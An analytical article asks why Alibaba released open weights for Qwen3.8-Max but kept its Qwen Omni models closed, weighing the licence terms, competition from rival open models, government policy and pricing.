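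Hardly anyone can run the published model anyway. Its 2.4 trillion parameters occupy 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits each, which would require 35 Nvidia H200 chips. Even at 4 bits, the weights would need nine, one more than a typical server holds. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model showed 978 downloads in a month, though that count is probably from soon after the release.

This bears on Alibaba Cloud's stated reason for withholding Qwen3.5-Omni's weights, which was that developers downloaded Omni models relatively little. Alibaba can't have expected many people to download a model of this size, but it released this one anyway. Low demand evidently didn't stop the company when it had some other reason to publish.

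### What the licence asks for

Before the weights came out, there were reports that Alibaba planned to take a share of large commercial users' revenue. Summaries of the published licence mention no fixed share. Instead, some companies must get a separate licence from Alibaba, which could presumably charge them a share of revenue for it.

Most users owe nothing under these terms, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares to the very permissive MIT licence with two additions. Anyone whose use of the model reaches more than 100 million monthly active users or brings in more than $20 million in monthly revenue has to credit Qwen. A company that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its annual revenue passes $50 million.

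eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) describes the second condition slightly differently. In its account, the condition applies to any "model as a service" or "AI work assistant", and what counts is the company's aggregate revenue over any 12 months in a row. Internal use is exempt, and so are some single-purpose tools and tools that have nothing to do with office work.

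Whether the limit applies to revenue from the service or from the whole company can determine whether a large company needs Alibaba's permission. Suppose that Tencent, Alibaba's rival in cloud computing, earned $5 million a year from hosting Qwen3.8-Max. If only that revenue counted, Tencent would be far below the limit and could continue for free. If all of Tencent's revenue counted, it would have needed permission from the first day. A small hosting firm would be free to compete either way. eWeek's reading is probably right, since it is more specific and a limit on aggregate revenue is harder to avoid by splitting up a product.

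eWeek goes too far, however, when it writes that any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll. A bank with billions in revenue can run the model for its own staff without asking Alibaba. The companies that have to negotiate are mostly those that would otherwise sell Qwen in competition with Alibaba Cloud.

That also weakens a benefit *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* expected from the release, which was that hosting firms would compete and lower the price for most developers, since few teams can run such a large model themselves. The firms with enough equipment to host 2.4 trillion parameters cheaply are often too big for the free licence.

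Alibaba could have applied the same terms to Qwen3.5-Omni that August, or to the new Omni model it launched in September. So from August on, fear of rival hosts is a weaker explanation for keeping Omni closed, unless Alibaba found after a few months that the terms hadn't protected its sales. Such a finding would also help explain Qwen4-Max.

### Why did Alibaba publish Qwen3.8-Max?

Competition from other open models is the best-supported explanation. While Alibaba kept its flagships closed, Moonshot AI and Z.ai took turns having the best open model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 days before Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, and published K3's weights about two weeks before Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max's.

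Kimi K3 also scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index, with 60 against 58 for Qwen3.8-Max. Each index task cost $0.86 with K3 and $1.13 with Qwen, which used more tokens. Two days after Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also scored 60. A customer who could not download Qwen3.8-Max could therefore have downloaded a model that was as good or better. Withholding the weights would have protected little revenue, and Alibaba would have lost whatever attention an open release could bring.

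Alibaba seems to have been short of such attention. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) cites a weekly ranking from OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many companies' models. Chinese companies had made eight of the ten most-used models, and the article names seven of those companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba isn't one of them, although the article is largely about Qwen. Qwen led by far in downloads from Hugging Face, but those were mostly of small and old models. Among developers choosing a model to pay for, Alibaba seems to have been falling behind companies that published their best work.

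The licence probably made the decision easier, but it's a poor explanation on its own. Alibaba had been writing its own licences since 2023 and could have written this one in time for Qwen3.7-Max, so something else must have made it want to publish in July.

Pressure from Beijing could have prompted Alibaba's announcement of 19 July. The Strategist suggests that the announcement was probably a response to Xi Jinping, China's president, who had just called for "open-source and openness" in a speech at the Shanghai conference. The timing fits this explanation well, but it is equally consistent with a response to Kimi K3.

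Xi used a four-character slogan, 开源开放, that is less specific than many commentators took it to be. It first appeared in a government AI policy in 2017. According to The Strategist, officials and state media have used it for research, software, data sets, cloud computing and even chip designs. It doesn't commit anyone to publishing the weights of a particular model. In a statement from a high-level meeting at the same conference, the chair called for an open-source ecosystem but also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property.

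But The Strategist cites a Reuters report from the same month that Chinese officials had held closed-door meetings with AI labs about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. If Alibaba had mainly wanted to please the government, it would have had reasons both to publish its flagship and to withhold it.

The documented policy is general encouragement, and the idea that Beijing told Alibaba to open Qwen3.8 is speculation. The Strategist infers a connection from the timing and doesn't cite any instruction to the company. Social media claims of an order deserve little weight unless they cite a document or a named official. State media welcomed the news. Zhang, writing for the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who says that closed models are products while open ones create ecosystems. But a government newspaper would probably have praised the release whether or not Beijing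 had asked Alibaba for it.

ChinaTalk predicted in April that the state would do little about the closures. So far that has been right, although top leaders have given open-source AI more public support than the forecast suggested. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max four months after Xi's speech, and there is no sign that this got the company into trouble. ChinaTalk was less accurate in arguing that Chinese companies could not afford to publish their best models. Moonshot, which has far less money than Alibaba, published one that July.

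Qwen4-Max is hard to fit into a single explanation. In November Alibaba still had its licence, Xi's speech was still official policy, and Moonshot was still a strong rival. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a computer's command line, while Qwen4-Max scored 48.5. Perhaps Alibaba decided that one open flagship had done enough for its reputation. Or perhaps July was unusual because a rival's success and a speech by the president came within a few days of each other, in front of an audience that Alibaba wanted to impress. The second seems slightly more likely, because the company made its promise while the conference was still in the news, before the model was on sale.

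### What the price of the next Omni model suggests

Alibaba's openness that August did not extend to Omni. On 18 September the company launched Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which takes in text, images, audio and video and has a context window of a million tokens. Alibaba found that it improved on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by an average of more than 26% across 30 evaluations, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026). The largest gains were in tasks where the model has to plan and use tools, such as making a music video or turning a recorded meeting into finished work. Alibaba rated the model ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on audio and close to it on video with sound.

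Alibaba kept the model closed that day but open-sourced Qwen-MM-Plugins, a set of tools for long tasks, and Qwen-Live Harness, which is for real-time conversation. Both help developers build products around the model, and the more they build, the more API access Alibaba sells.

One of Alibaba's demonstrations shows what customers can't do without a model's weights. The company had the new model improve an older one, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, at recognising Sichuanese, a variety of Chinese spoken by tens of millions of people. In 12 hours the older model's character error rate fell from 25.79% to 15.30%. The engineers could do this because they had the older model's weights. Outsiders can download those weights and try the same thing, though only for research, but they can't do so with Qwen3.5-Omni.

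The price was the more surprising part of the launch. An hour of audio input cost over 98% less than before, and an hour of video with sound over 93% less. TechNode reports input prices as low as 0.8 yuan (about 11 cents) per million tokens. *가격은 5분의 1인데 오디오는 더 잘 알아듣는다…중국 AI 기업의 도전장* (송, 2026) puts that at a fifth of Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Audio pricing could explain such a large cut. AI/ML API, a reseller, lists Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at $1.82 for text, image or video input and $14.30 for audio, presumably per million tokens, though Alibaba's own prices may have been lower. At the reseller's price, an hour of audio, or 22,500 tokens, would cost 32 cents. If the new model uses the same number of tokens and Alibaba charges 0.8 yuan per million for audio as well, an hour would cost about a quarter of a cent. That is roughly 99% less, close to the cut Alibaba announced.

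Part of the 98% cut comes from comparing different products, a Flash model and a Plus model. Flash models are smaller and were always cheaper. The rest seems to come from Alibaba dropping its surcharge for audio. The reseller's price for audio was almost eight times its price for text, and Alibaba had charged a similar multiple for Qwen3-Omni. By September, Omni-Flash input started at the same price as input to Qwen3.8-Flash, a model without Omni in its name. 第一财经's *阿里云：8月27日12时起下调Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had cut the Qwen3.8-Flash input price from 1 yuan to 0.8 on 27 August.

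This is hard to square with the simplest version of the revenue explanation, in which Alibaba withheld Omni so that it could charge more as the only seller. If the price falls by a fraction *d*, usage has to grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − *d*)

to bring in the same revenue. For a cut of 98%, that factor is 50. A customer who used to send Alibaba 100 hours of recordings a month would have to send 5,000, or Alibaba would have to find 49 more customers like that one. For video with sound, a 93% cut requires about 14 times as much use.

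Alibaba may have expected growth on that scale. Token use on Model Studio had been rising quickly, and an AI agent that watches video all day can use far more tokens than a person who occasionally uploads a recording. Given Eddie Wu's ambitions for hosted models, the company might accept very low prices for a while to get customers used to its API. In this version of the revenue explanation, Alibaba withholds the weights to bring customers to its own platform, and the price of each token matters less than that.

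But very low prices also make rival hosts less of a threat. A firm that downloaded the weights would have to rent or buy chips and would find it hard to undercut 0.8 yuan per million tokens. Most customers would have had little reason to leave Alibaba even if the weights had been free. Those who wanted to download the model for privacy or research weren't choosing on price, and Alibaba had less to lose by letting them.

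The price cut came almost six months after the decision on Qwen3.5-Omni, so it is limited evidence of what Alibaba was thinking in March. The company could have planned to charge a premium for sound, found that few customers would pay it, and changed its mind.

Prices in the Max line also give little sign that Alibaba could charge more for closed models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists that closed model at $2.50 per million input tokens. The open Qwen3.8-Max cost $2.00 when Alibaba hosted it, and the closed Qwen4-Max costs $1.50. In China, Alibaba charged 12 yuan for both Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, so publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max made no difference to the list price. By Alibaba's own measurements, Qwen4-Max also needed fewer tokens, and the average cost of a task on one internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. AI prices were falling so quickly that any premium for closed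 weights would be hard to see, but the premium can't have been large enough to stop the fall.

### Are the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni available now?

Probably not. There is no good evidence that Alibaba had published the weights of any Qwen3.5-Omni or Qwen3.8-Omni model by early December 2026.

*Qwen3.5-Omni API Pricing, Limits, and Deployment Options (2026)*, a post on the blog of the vendor WaveSpeedAI, is the one source that claims otherwise. It calls Light "the open-weight tier" and says readers can run it for free on their own equipment. But Light disappeared after the launch announcement, and the writer most likely guessed that the smallest of the three variants would be open. That would be a sensible way to divide them, and it is roughly what Alibaba did with its text models.

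Qwen's list of open releases contained no Omni model as of 21 August, but the list covers the main series of models, so Qwen could have announced an Omni release elsewhere. The September launch is stronger evidence that Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba used Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus as the baseline and promoted the two sets of tools it was giving away, so it would probably have mentioned weights for the older model if it had released any.

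Developers who want to run an Alibaba Omni model on their own machines are therefore apparently still using Qwen3-Omni, more than 14 months after its release. Alibaba would give up less by publishing the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni now than it would have in March, since it now sells a better model for a small fraction of the price. But it has rarely, if ever, published a hosted-only model after replacing it.
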